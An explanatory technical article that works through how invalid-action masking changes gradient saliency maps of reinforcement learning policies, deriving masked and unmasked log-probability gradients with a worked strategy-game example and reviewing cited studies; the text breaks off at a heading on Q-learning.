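# How invalid-action masking changes gradient saliency maps of reinforcement learning policies

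## What are action masks and gradient saliency?

Invalid-action masking keeps a reinforcement learning agent from choosing actions that the rules forbid in its current state. A gradient saliency map helps explain a neural network by showing how strongly a small change in each input affects one of the network's outputs. For a masked agent, that output can come from before or after the mask is applied, and the two choices can produce different maps for the same agent in the same state.

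### From a state to a probability

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a description of the current state at each step, takes an action and gets a reward from its environment. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes a state as a set of features, each with its own range of values, and a policy as the mapping from states to actions. The features can be the pixels of a screen or a few numbers, such as the amount of gold a player has. Many policies are stochastic, meaning they assign a probability to every action and the agent draws its next action from that distribution.

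A policy network is a neural network that does this job. It takes the features as input, and its last layer holds one number for every action on a fixed list. That number is the action's logit, written z: a raw score, positive or negative, with no natural unit. A function known as the softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

π(a) = exp z(a) / Σ exp z(b), with the sum over every action b on the list.

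The exponential makes each score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. The resulting distribution over all actions, legal or not, is the unmasked policy π. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because the constant cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction, so only the differences between logits affect what the agent does. Because exponentials are always positive, a softmax over finite logits never gives any action a probability of exactly zero, even an illegal one.

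As a running example, suppose a worker in a simple strategy game has four actions: harvest, move, attack and build. In one state, the network's logits for them are ln 2, 0, 0 and ln 4, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Their exponentials are 2, 1, 1 and 4, which sum to 8, so the unmasked policy assigns probabilities of 0.25 to harvest, 0.125 to move, 0.125 to attack and 0.5 to build.

Without a mask, the network would select the build action for the worker half the time, but there are too few minerals for a building.

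### Why the legal actions change

A network's output layer has a fixed size, but the number of actions available to a player changes from state to state. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) describes the usual workaround, which is to combine the actions of all states into one list and use that list in every state. For Dota 2, a team battle game, the list has 1,837,080 entries. One of them might be buying an item, which is valid in some states but invalid when the player doesn't have enough gold.

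Other games have the same problem. In StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, the move command is available only while the player has a unit selected (Vinyals et al., 2017, *StarCraft II*). AlphaZero's chess network covers 4,672 possible moves (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017), but White has only 20 legal ones at the start of a game. Researchers use μRTS, a small real-time strategy game, because it keeps the main difficulties of the genre but needs little computing power. In μRTS, both the number of units to command and the actions available to each unit depend on the state (Huang, Ontañón et al., 2021, *Gym-μRTS*).

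Real agents face restrictions much like the worker's. *TStarBots* (2018), a paper on agents for the full game of StarCraft II, notes that some buildings and units require enough stored minerals or gas, or an earlier building, and that a list of available actions excludes those whose requirements aren't met at each step. The practice continues in *Two-Bridge* (2026), a StarCraft II benchmark in which the agent can attack only when enemies are present and move only when friendly units are alive.

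Instead of masking illegal actions, a designer can have the environment ignore them and give a small penalty each time, so that the agent learns the rules itself. Huang and Ontañón compared this approach with masking on a simple harvesting task in μRTS. Part of each action was choosing a unit to command, and usually only two squares of the map held a unit that the agent could choose. A randomly picked square is therefore valid 2 times in 16 on a 4×4 map, but only 2 times in 576 on a 24×24 map.

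Agents trained with a mask averaged a return of 40 on all four map sizes. With penalties, one setting also reached 40 on the smallest map, but no setting got above 0.5 on the largest. These are averages over four random seeds on a single task, so they don't prove that penalties always fail, but they do explain why designers of agents with very long action lists use masks.

### How a mask works

An action mask is a list that marks each action as legal or illegal in a given state. The environment or its rules supply the mask for each state. The legal actions form the legal set, V. In the worker's state, V contains harvest, move and attack.

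Programs commonly apply the mask to the logits, before the softmax. The recipe that Huang and Ontañón give is short:

1. Keep the logit of every legal action as it is.
2. Replace the logit of every illegal action by a very large negative number M, for instance minus one hundred million.
3. Apply the softmax to the altered list.

The exponential of minus one hundred million is so close to zero that a computer stores it as zero. The illegal actions drop out of the sum, and what remains is a softmax over the legal set only. This is the masked policy π', from which the agent acts:

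π'(a) = exp z(a) / Σ exp z(b), with the sum over the actions b in V, and π'(a) = 0 if a is illegal.

For the worker, the exponentials 2, 1, 1 and 4 become 2, 1, 1 and 0. They sum to 4, so the masked policy is 0.5 for harvest, 0.25 for move, 0.25 for attack and 0 for build. Since M is a constant, the replacement changes the policy's gradients as well as its probabilities.

*Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) applies the same replacement outside games, to factory scheduling in which jobs arrive at random and machines break down.

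Some programs work in the other order. AlphaZero sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and then rescales the remaining ones so that they add up to 1. The StarCraft II agents of Vinyals and colleagues also mask and rescale, though only for the choice of command and not for its arguments, such as the point on the screen where a unit should go. The order makes no difference to the resulting policy. Let m be the illegal mass, the total probability that the unmasked policy gives to illegal actions. Then for every legal action

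π'(a) = π(a) / (1 − m).

The worker's illegal mass is 0.5, all on build, so masking doubles the probability of each legal action. Harvest remains twice as likely as move, but the most likely action changes from build under π to harvest under π'.

In the worker's game, the environment computes the mask without using the policy network. A line of code compares the bank with the price of a building and marks build as illegal. The network's score for build stays at ln 4, the highest of the four, but the mask overrides it.

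### Gradient saliency

The gradient of an output with respect to the inputs is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each input. Each derivative measures how fast the output rises or falls as that input increases slightly and the others stay fixed. A saliency map uses these derivatives, computed with the network's weights held fixed. Training also uses gradients, but it takes derivatives with respect to the weights in order to update them.

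Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced gradient saliency maps for image classifiers. They start with a simple case in which the score of a class is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so the size of each pixel's weight measures how much that pixel matters to the score. A deep network is not a weighted sum overall, but a weighted sum approximates it near any given image. The weights of that approximation are the partial derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels, evaluated at that image. The derivatives with the largest magnitudes mark the pixels where a small change would move the score the most. One backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives.

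Simonyan and colleagues kept only the absolute value of each derivative. The worker example also keeps the sign, which shows whether increasing an input raises or lowers an output. The worker's network has three inputs: minerals nearby, enemy nearby and minerals banked. The table lists the gradient of each logit with respect to these inputs, in that order, alongside the quantities already calculated.

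| Action | Legal? | Logit z | Unmasked policy π | Masked policy π' | Gradient of the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | yes | ln 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | (2, 0, 0) |
| Move | yes | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | (0, 0, 0) |
| Attack | yes | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | (0, 2, 0) |
| Build | no | ln 4 | 0.5 | 0 | (0, 0, 4) |

If minerals nearby goes up by 0.01, the harvest logit goes up by about 0.02 and the other three logits don't change. The build logit goes up with the amount in the bank, which makes sense for a worker that can build only when it has the money. Unlike in a real network, each input here changes exactly one logit, so if an input other than minerals nearby appears in a map for harvest, its effect must come through the softmax.

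Gradient maps have two limits, whether or not the agent is masked. A derivative describes the effect of small changes around the current state, so it can be a very poor guide to what would happen if an input changed a lot. Its size also depends on the input's units. If minerals are expressed in hundreds, the derivative becomes a hundred times larger, even though the agent hasn't changed.

In a survey of papers up to 2024, Saulières counts 32 works that use saliency maps to explain a reinforcement learning agent's choice of action. Only seven of them use gradients. Ten perturb the input and measure the effect on the agent, and 15 take the map from an attention mechanism, a module that makes the network give more weight to some parts of the image. Most saliency experiments used Atari 2600 games, where every joystick command is always available, so researchers rarely have to decide whether to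 compute gradients before or after a mask.

### Four outputs to explain

Gradient saliency differentiates a single number, called the explained output, which the person drawing the map chooses. This number can come from an internal layer of the agent's network, as in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which averages the gradients over 20 noisy copies of the input to smooth the result. Saliency maps for image classifiers also involve a choice between raw scores and probabilities, as Lerma and Lucas (2023) show in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, but without a mask that changes from one input to the next.

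Four candidates are worth comparing for a masked agent. The last column of the table gives their values for the harvest action in the worker's state, and the bottom row uses move as the rival action.

| Explained output | Formula | Logits that enter it | Value for harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logit | z(a) | that of a alone | 0.69 |
| Unmasked log-probability | log π(a) = z(a) − log Σ exp z(b), over all actions b | all four | −1.39 |
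| Masked log-probability | log π'(a) = z(a) − log Σ exp z(b), over b in V | the three legal ones | −0.69 |
| Logit difference | z(a) − z(c), for two legal actions a and c | those of a and c | 0.69 |

Pre-mask saliency is a map of the raw logit or the unmasked log-probability, both of which are computed without the mask. Post-mask saliency is a map of the masked probability or its logarithm.

The table lists logarithms because they turn the softmax fraction into a subtraction, which makes the derivatives easier to follow. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. So for a single action in a single state, the saliency maps of the probability and its logarithm have the same proportions and differ only in overall strength, as long as the probability isn't zero. An illegal action has a masked probability of zero, so its logarithm is undefined. A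 program that uses a finite M will still return a very large negative number, whose size depends on the programmer's choice of M.

The mask doesn't change the logits of legal actions, so the logit difference between two legal actions is the same before and after masking, and neither label fits it. The difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two actions' probabilities, under both π and π'. For harvest and move, that ratio is 2, and its logarithm is the 0.69 in the bottom row.

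## Which gradients does a mask remove, and which does it redirect?

A mask removes the illegal logits from the gradient of a legal action's log-probability and redirects their weight to the legal logits. Both effects occur because the mask drops the illegal actions' terms from the softmax denominator.

### The derivative of a masked log-probability

The masked log-probability of a legal action a is

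log π'(a) = z(a) − log S, where S = Σ exp z(b) over the actions b in V.

Suppose one logit, z(k), rises slightly while the others stay fixed. The first term, z(a), rises at rate 1 if k is a itself and otherwise doesn't change. The second term depends on z(k) only through S. The derivative of log S is the derivative of S divided by S, which for a legal action k is exp z(k) / S, or π'(k). An illegal action has no term in S, so its logit has no effect. The derivative of log π'(a) with respect to z(k) is therefore

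- 1 − π'(a) if k is a itself,
- −π'(k) if k is another legal action,
- 0 if k is illegal.

The unmasked log-probability has the same derivative with π in place of π', but the zero case disappears because every action on the list has a term in the sum. These are the weights for the worker's harvest action:

| Logit | Weight in log π(harvest) | Weight in log π'(harvest) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
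| Harvest | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Move | −0.125 | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| Attack | −0.125 | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| Build (illegal) | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |

Without the mask, the build logit has a weight of −0.5, so raising it slightly lowers the log-probability of harvest by half as much. The mask sets that weight to zero. The weights in each column must still add up to zero, because raising all the logits equally leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the −0.5 is redistributed among the legal logits in proportion to their masked probabilities. Half goes to harvest and a quarter each to move and attack. As a result, harvest's weight falls from 0.75 to 0.5, and the weights of move and attack double.

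The same rule holds for any set of actions. If the illegal actions have total probability m before masking, the mask removes a total weight of −m from their logits and adds −m π'(k) to the weight of each legal action k.

### The same derivative in training

Huang and Ontañón worked through a four-action example of this derivative to study training, not saliency. Each episode lasts one step, the reward is always 1, and the policy's only parameters are the four logits, all equal to 1. Each action therefore has a probability of 0.25. If the agent chooses the first action, the training gradient is [0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25]. If the third action is masked as illegal, the other three probabilities rise to 0.33, and the gradient for the same choice becomes [0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33]. The masked action's probability of 0.25 is split equally among the three legal actions, which lowers each of their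 gradient entries by about 0.08.

These training gradients match the derivative above only because the parameters here are the logits. In a real network, a training gradient carries on from the logits back to the network's weights, and a saliency gradient carries on to the inputs. (The general formula printed with the example also has a small slip: for the actions that the agent didn't choose, it uses the chosen action's probability instead of their own. With four equal probabilities this changes nothing, and *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* gives the formula with the right indices.)

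The example led Huang and Ontañón to ask whether masked training is sound. Policy gradient methods rely on a theorem that gives the gradient of the expected total reward for any policy whose probabilities are differentiable in its parameters. A mask comes from outside the network, so it isn't obvious that the theorem still applies. They prove that it does. In a fixed state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with the constant M, and both operations are differentiable. The masked policy π' is therefore differentiable too, and training computes its true policy gradient.

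The derivative hardly depends on how the mask is written. In *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025) remove illegal logits exactly by setting them to minus infinity. Replacing a logit with a finite M also gives it a derivative of exactly zero, because M is a constant. *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a third version, which adds M to the illegal logit. The logit then keeps a weight of −π'(k), but π'(k) is so small that a computer rounds it to zero. With a much milder penalty, such as adding −20 to the worker's build logit, the weight would be about two billionths, which is negligible but not zero.

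### From logits to inputs

An input can change the log-probability of an action only by changing the logits. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the inputs is the sum of the logit gradients, each multiplied by its weight from the derivative above. Lerma and Lucas write out this sum for the ordinary softmax of an image classifier. For a masked policy it becomes

∇ log π'(a) = ∇z(a) − Σ π'(b) ∇z(b), with the sum over the actions b in V.

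The masked map for an action is the gradient of its logit minus the average logit gradient of the legal actions, weighted by the masked probabilities. The unmasked map subtracts the average over all actions, weighted by π. Both calculations hold the mask fixed, even though a large enough change to an input could make other actions legal.

For the worker, the average over all four actions is

0.25 × (2, 0, 0) + 0.125 × (0, 0, 0) + 0.125 × (0, 2, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 0, 4) = (0.5, 0.25, 2),

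and the average over the three legal actions is

0.5 × (2, 0, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 0, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 2, 0) = (1, 0.5, 0).

Subtracting each average from harvest's own logit gradient, (2, 0, 0), gives the maps:

| Explained output for harvest | Minerals nearby | Enemy nearby | Minerals banked | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logit | 2 | 0 | 0 | Minerals nearby |
| Unmasked log-probability | 1.5 | −0.25 | −2 | Minerals banked |
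| Masked log-probability | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | Minerals nearby |
| Gap (unmasked minus masked) | 0.5 | 0.25 | −2 | Minerals banked |

The top-ranked feature depends on whether the map is computed for the masked or the unmasked output. In the unmasked map, it is the amount of minerals in the bank, with a negative sign. In the masked map, the bank has no influence and nearby minerals rank first.

Each map is correct for its own quantity. If minerals banked rises by 0.01, the build logit rises by 0.04 and the unmasked probability of harvest falls from 0.25 to 0.245, but the masked probability stays at exactly 0.5. The agent acts from the masked policy, so a small increase in minerals banked doesn't change its behavior in this state as long as build remains illegal.

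The entry for enemy nearby shows the redirected weight. A nearby enemy raises the score for attack, which lowers the probability of harvest. Under π, attack has a probability of one eighth, and build accounts for most of the probability not assigned to harvest. Masking build raises attack's probability to a quarter, so the same enemy lowers harvest's log-probability twice as much.

The raw logit's map is the same with or without the mask, and it shows nothing about harvest's rivals, legal or illegal.

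### The illegal-mass identity

The gap between the unmasked and masked maps has a simple formula. It starts from the relation π'(a) = π(a) / (1 − m), which holds because the two fractions have the same top, exp z(a), and the sum over the legal actions is a share 1 − m of the sum over all of them. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

log π(a) = log π'(a) + log(1 − m).

For a legal action a, the unmasked log-probability log π(a) is the sum of the log-probability of choosing a from among the legal actions and the log-probability that the unmasked policy chooses any legal action. For harvest, log π(a) is −1.39 and each of the two terms is −0.69. A saliency map of log π(a) therefore mixes the gradients of both terms.

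To get the gap, take the gradient of log(1 − m). Write L for the average legal logit gradient, weighted by π', and I for the average illegal logit gradient, weighted by each illegal action's share of the illegal mass. Since 1 − m is the legal sum of exponentials divided by the full sum, its logarithm is a difference of two logarithms. The gradient of the first is L. The gradient of the second is the average over all actions, which is (1 − m)L + mI. Subtracting leaves

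∇ log π(a) − ∇ log π'(a) = m (L − I).

In the worker's state, m is 0.5, L is (1, 0.5, 0) and I is (0, 0, 4), so the gap is 0.5 × (1, 0.5, −4) = (0.5, 0.25, −2), as in the table.

The action a doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the gap is the same for every legal action in a state. The unmasked maps for move and attack also contain an entry of −2 for minerals banked, and in both it is the largest entry. The worker's choices among legal actions don't depend on its bank balance, though someone comparing the three unmasked maps might conclude that they do. The shared gap cancels out in a logit difference, so the map for harvest minus move is (2, 0, 0) whether it is computed from the logits, π or π'.

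Parts of this identity appear in papers on shielding, a method for safe reinforcement learning that blocks actions likely to break a safety rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) defines a shielded policy by multiplying each action's probability by the chance that the action is safe, then dividing by the total chance that the original policy picks a safe action. When each action is either certainly safe or certainly unsafe, this is the relation between π and π' above, with 1 − m as the divisor. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to options, which are sequences of actions such as driving to the next intersection.

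The gradient form has a published counterpart for continuous actions, such as the thrust of a drone's rotors. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) cuts off a policy's probability distribution outside an allowed region and shows that the masked gradient equals the unmasked gradient minus the gradient of the logarithm of the probability inside that region. These gradients are taken with respect to the network's parameters and are used for training. The version for input maps, with its split into legal and illegal averages, is derived from the same algebra and is not a result from any of these papers.

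### What happens when the extra term is left out

A program can choose actions with the masked policy π' and still compute the gradient of the unmasked policy π. This could happen by accident in a saliency map if the code computes π, sets the illegal entries to zero and divides by 1 − m, but treats the divisor as a constant when it takes the derivative. The code then outputs the probabilities of π', but its saliency map for a legal action's log-probability is that of π, because the derivative omits the gradient of log(1 − m).

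Some training programs also treat the allowed probability as a constant. Stolz and colleagues did this because their actions were continuous, which made the allowed probability an integral over a many-sided region, and they had no practical way to differentiate it. They suggest that this approximation may explain why the method converged slightly worse in training. Any such effect is hard to see in their final results. On all three tasks where they tested this mask, its average return was higher than that of at least one of two other masks whose gradients they computed exactly. With a finite list of actions, the integral is a sum, so the approximation is unnecessary.

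Huang and Ontañón tested a shortcut they call naive invalid action masking, in which agents sample actions from the masked policy π' but learn from the gradient of log π, where π is the unmasked policy. On the 24×24 harvesting map, these agents needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for agents trained with the full masked gradient. Their policy also changed much more between updates than in any of the other experiments. On the smallest map, however, the naive agents had a higher average return, 59.6 compared with 40. They had learned to cross the map and harvest extra resources on the other side.

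Yang and colleagues explain why the shortcut is risky even if it sometimes works. Training updates the unmasked policy π while the agent explores with the masked policy π'. The usual guarantee of reaching an optimal policy requires that the agent can try every action to which π gives nonzero probability, but the mask prevents it from trying illegal ones. These results show that the term log(1 − m) can be large enough to matter in a real agent, but they are about learning and don't show that an unmasked saliency map is misleading.

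### How large the gap gets

The gap is proportional to the illegal mass, so it shrinks when the network already gives illegal actions little probability. In the worker's state, suppose the build logit drops while the legal logits and all the logit gradients stay the same. The masked map remains (1, −0.5, 0), and the unmasked map for harvest is

(1 + m, −0.5 + 0.5m, −4m).

When the illegal mass m is 0.01, the gradient is (1.01, −0.495, −0.04), and the difference would be too small to see on a screen. Minerals banked exceeds enemy nearby in magnitude once m passes one ninth, and becomes the top-ranked feature once m passes one third.

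The maps can differ even when the illegal mass m is small. If the illegal logits respond very steeply to some input, I is large, so the gap can be large too. The masked map can also be so small that even a small gap is large relative to it. For example, when the agent is almost certain to choose harvest, the weight 1 − π'(harvest) and the weights of the other legal logits are all close to zero. When only one move is legal, the masked map is zero and the unmasked map consists entirely of the gap.

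Computing m for a given state requires only the logits and the mask. Before training, m is usually large. A new network gives all actions roughly equal logits, so its illegal mass is about the fraction of actions that are illegal. On the 24×24 map, where an agent can usually choose only 2 of the 576 squares, that fraction is 0.997.

Training with a mask doesn't directly lower this number, because the masked derivative for an illegal logit is zero. As the job-shop paper points out, an update lowers the score of a legal action that turned out badly but doesn't penalize an illegal one. An illegal logit can still drift, since all the logits share network weights and the action may be legal in other states, but the masked gradient doesn't push it toward a low value in the states where it's illegal.

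Huang and Ontañón's experiments suggest that the illegal mass can stay high. When agents trained with a mask were run without it on the 24×24 map, they chose an invalid square about 151 times per episode. Episodes last at most 200 steps, so the average illegal mass for the choice of square was at least 0.75 in the states the agents visited. On the 4×4 map the count was 81, which implies an average of at least 0.4. Both figures probably overstate the illegal mass in the states a masked agent would visit in normal play. The game discards invalid choices, so an agent without a mask can get stuck in a state with a high illegal mass and add to the count at every step.

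*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a more severe failure after removing the mask in Craftax, a crafting and dungeon game with 43 actions. Agents with three network designs, all trained with a mask, earned average returns between 30.4 and 45.6 with it and −0.9 without it. This drop is consistent with a large illegal mass but doesn't measure it, since a few illegal choices at critical moments could also ruin an episode. The paper gives more direct evidence for agents trained without a mask. Early in training, fewer than 15% of the actions they chose were valid, which implies an average illegal mass above 0.85.

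Designers can also deliberately reduce m, the total probability of the illegal actions. One of the two methods in the job-shop paper does this by adding a penalty of a constant times m to the training loss. The more this penalty reduces m, the closer the unmasked map should come to the masked one.

Other masks may have the opposite effect. Stappert and colleagues use masks to enforce rules of thumb as well as hard rules, for example by ruling out inventory orders far from the amount a simple heuristic recommends. The network may favor one of the excluded orders with good reason. In that case m is largest in the states where the network and the heuristic favor different orders, and a manager is likely to want an explanation in those states.

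## What does saliency computed before masking report?

A saliency map computed before masking shows how sensitive an action's raw logit or unmasked log-probability is to each input. The agent acts on neither quantity, and either map can change while the agent's behavior stays the same.

### Adding the same function to every logit

Adding the same amount g(x) to every logit in a state x leaves the softmax output unchanged, even if g(x) varies between states, but it changes the gradient of each logit by ∇g. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) make this argument for image classifiers in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* and conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

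Suppose g is zero in the worker's current state but has the gradient (0, 5, 0) there. Adding g to all four logits changes harvest's raw-logit map from (2, 0, 0) to (2, 5, 0). The "enemy nearby" feature now ranks first, although adding g doesn't change the probability of choosing harvest in any state.

The unmasked log-probability avoids this problem because its weights on the logits add up to zero, so ∇g cancels. Lerma and Lucas show the same cancellation for the softmax outputs of a classifier. They point out that two training runs could produce classifiers with matching outputs but very different saliency maps of their raw scores.

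Log-probabilities also have a weakness. Srinivas and Fleuret consider adding a tiny, rapidly oscillating wave to a classifier's loss, the negative log-probability of the correct class. The wave barely changes the loss but can change its gradient a lot because the wave is so steep. This case is less worrying than the shift because it needs an extremely jagged function and slightly alters the outputs, while a shift can be smooth and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

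### A classifier with misleading heatmaps

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, modified VGG19, an image classifier already trained on a large collection of photographs. They summed the activations in the top-left cell of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to the score of every class. This did not change the probabilities.

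They then drew heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the activations of a late layer. In the altered network, the heatmaps based on raw scores highlighted the upper left corner of the image for both the soccer ball and maze classes. The alteration didn't change the heatmaps based on softmax outputs for either class.

More training wouldn't remove the added amount from the altered network. This amount has no effect on the probabilities, so the derivative of the loss with respect to it is zero.

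Lerma and Lucas made this change by hand and illustrated it with a few images. They suggest that a similar change could arise by accident, but their experiment doesn't show how often that happens. Masking doesn't remove such a shift, because it leaves the logits of legal actions unchanged.

### Why raw-logit maps often look sensible

In ordinary classifiers, raw-logit maps tend to be well structured and to agree with people's sense of which pixels matter. Srinivas and Fleuret found this puzzling because the maps could look like anything. They proposed that a classifier's logits can also serve as a rough model of what images in each class look like, with exp z proportional to the joint probability density of an image and a class. If all classes are equally common, the gradient of a class's logit then shows which pixel changes would make the image more typical of that class. The maps would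 look sensible when this implicit model resembles the real distribution of images.

They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They trained one version of a standard network with a penalty that improves the implicit model and another with a penalty that worsens it. They then replaced the pixels that each map ranked as least important and measured how well the classifier still performed. Maps from the improved version did better than those from the standard network, and maps from the worsened version did worst. Map quality didn't follow classification accuracy, since the improved version classified 72.2% of test images correctly and the worsened one 74.9%.

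In another test, Srinivas and Fleuret used the gradients of each version to find pixels that were unimportant to the standard network. The improved version's gradients did this better than the standard network's own. A map can therefore pass such a test without describing how the network it came from makes decisions. They advise practitioners to avoid tools based on logit gradients where possible.

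These experiments used image classifiers, so it's uncertain whether the explanation carries over to game-playing agents. If it does, the raw-logit map for harvest would show what makes a state typical of harvesting, which is different from why the worker prefers harvesting to moving.

### Illegal logits are even less constrained

With a mask, the logits can vary in a second way without affecting behavior. The masked policy doesn't use the build logit when build is illegal, so in those states the logit can be any function of the input. The legal logits can also all shift by the same amount without the illegal logits shifting with them.

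The table compares the original worker with three altered ones. All four act identically, but their saliency maps for harvest differ. The inputs are listed in the usual order: minerals nearby, enemy nearby and minerals banked.

| Worker | Raw logit | Unmasked log-probability | Masked log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 0, 0) | (1.5, −0.25, −2) | (1, −0.5, 0) |
| g added to all four logits | (2, 5, 0) | (1.5, −0.25, −2) | (1, −0.5, 0) |
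| g added to the three legal logits only | (2, 5, 0) | (1.5, 2.25, −2) | (1, −0.5, 0) |
| Build logit's gradient changed from (0, 0, 4) to (0, 6, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (1.5, −3.25, 0) | (1, −0.5, 0) |

The masked map is the same in every row. In the unmasked map, a nearby enemy appears to be the main reason to harvest in the second-to-last row and the main reason not to harvest in the last row, where the bank's influence also disappears.

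These changes don't have to affect states where the worker can afford a building. A network can add a function multiplied by the worker's shortfall, which is the price minus the bank balance, or zero if the bank holds enough. The added term is then zero whenever build is legal, so the worker chooses between building and harvesting as before.

This argument covers more logit changes than the classifier one. A classifier's output depends on all its logits, so only adding the same amount to every logit leaves the output unchanged. In a masked agent with thousands of actions, most actions may be illegal in any one state, and each of their logits can vary separately without affecting the output.

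### What shared weights preserve

The argument covers what a network could compute, but the logits of illegal actions in a trained network aren't random. All the logits depend on the same internal features, and the weights that turn those features into the build logit are trained in states where build is legal. The build logit in a poor state is therefore an extrapolation from richer states. If it rises with the bank balance, that is probably because building led to higher reward when the worker had money.

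*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a chess network that connects the logits of legal and illegal moves even more closely. For each of the 64 squares, the network computes one vector for moves that start there and another for moves that end there. The logit of a move is the scaled dot product of its start vector and its end vector, apart from some special handling for pawn promotions. The illegal pawn move from e2 to e5 shares its start vector with the legal move from e2 to e4, so training on one also affects the other's logit. The two logits can still take any values independently if the vectors have at least 64 entries, because some choice of vectors can then produce any 64 × 64 table of logits.

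Huang and Ontañón provide evidence that illegal logits carry some information. On the 24×24 map, their agents still earned an average return of 17.4 after the mask was removed, down from 40. Each point requires a successful command to a unit, and an agent choosing squares at random would pick a usable unit less than once in a 200-step episode. The network had therefore learned to score usable squares higher than most others, but it still made many invalid choices, so the scores were far from reliable.

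Shared weights can also fail completely, as in *Strategies for Using Proximal Policy Optimization in Mobile Puzzle Games* (2020), where an agent with a strict mask soon earned high rewards but its training collapsed after about 1.5 million steps. The unmasked policy had put 100% of its probability on an invalid action. In such a state, the unmasked map for any legal action is that action's logit gradient minus the invalid action's, so it leaves out the other legal actions.

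### The case for pre-mask maps

Unlike post-mask maps, pre-mask maps can show which inputs affect the network's score for a forbidden action. In the worker's current state, the masked probability of build is always zero, so its gradient is zero too. The raw logit of build has the gradient (0, 0, 4), so the network's score for build depends on the bank. A developer might want to know this when deciding whether the agent could run without its mask, or when checking whether a mask based on a rule of thumb is blocking an action the network is right to score highly.

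Raw-logit maps also don't become zero just because few moves are legal. If the rules allowed only harvest, the masked map would be zero for every input, but the raw-logit map would still be (2, 0, 0). That map would show how the inputs affect the network's score for harvest. It wouldn't explain why the worker harvests, because the worker would do so whatever the score. Lerma and Lucas accept a similar argument for classifiers. Softmax gradients tend to vanish when the classifier is almost certain, so they suggest that methods prone to this problem may do better with raw scores.

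Experiments also support using raw scores (logits). Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, trained image classifiers to switch to a chosen class whenever an image contained a planted pattern, then checked whether saliency maps highlighted that pattern. For methods based on input gradients, maps of logits located the pattern better than maps of probabilities. Grad-CAM and a related method tended to do better with probabilities, and the differences shrank as the number of classes grew.

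This result suggests that common shifts don't ruin raw-logit maps in typical classifiers. It doesn't establish whether the same is true for illegal actions, because the planted pattern affected a class that the classifier could choose and had been trained to score.

### A chess study based on logits

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, analyzes raw logits in Maia-3, the version of Chessformer that predicts human moves. Maia-3 takes a player's skill rating as an input, and Litman wanted to know where in the network the computation happens as that rating rises. He removed the attention heads, which pass information between squares, one at a time and recorded how much the logit of one move changed. He then averaged the heads' layer numbers, weighting each head by the size of its effect.

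As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, this average moved 0.85 layers deeper for knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, and 0.34 layers deeper for the best other move in the same positions. The choice of output raises the same problem for taking gradients as for removing heads, though the two methods differ.

Litman's reason for using logits is that a move's logit "has meaning independent of the status of alternative moves". This is true of the formula, which doesn't include any other move's logit. But a change in one logit may have no effect on play. If removing a head lowers all 4,352 logits by 0.5, the study records an effect of 0.5 even though the policy doesn't change. Such shifts can happen in Chessformer. If all the start vectors have the same component along some direction, and all the end vectors have the same component along that direction, the product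 of the two components is added to every logit.

A second measurement in the study has a related weakness. Litman looked for the depth at which a fork's logit passes 75% of its final value. He preferred this to tracking the move's rank, because a rank also changes when the network suppresses other moves. But adding the same constant to every logit can change the measured depth without changing the probabilities. For example, a logit that rises from 2 to 4 starts at 50% of its final value. With 10 added to every logit, it rises from 12 to 14 and starts above 75%.

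The comparison within positions partly answers this concern. A common shift changes the logits of the fork and the other move by the same amount, so it can't by itself explain the main finding about knight forks, the gap between 0.85 and 0.34. The deepening that Litman found in every type of move, including quiet moves and blunders, is less certain. Repeating the analysis with the logit difference between the fork and the best other move would remove any common shift.

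Looking at one move's logit can also hide how a component affects the logits of other moves. In *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* (2026), Litman describes a head whose removal changed the logits of knight forks by −2.78 on average. No other head in the same layer changed them by more than 0.14. The head looked like a fork detector, but Litman later called the picture from this evidence "spurious". The September paper describes the head's distinctive role as suppressing aimless knight moves, which measurements on forks alone couldn't have revealed.

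### Action values in Q-learning

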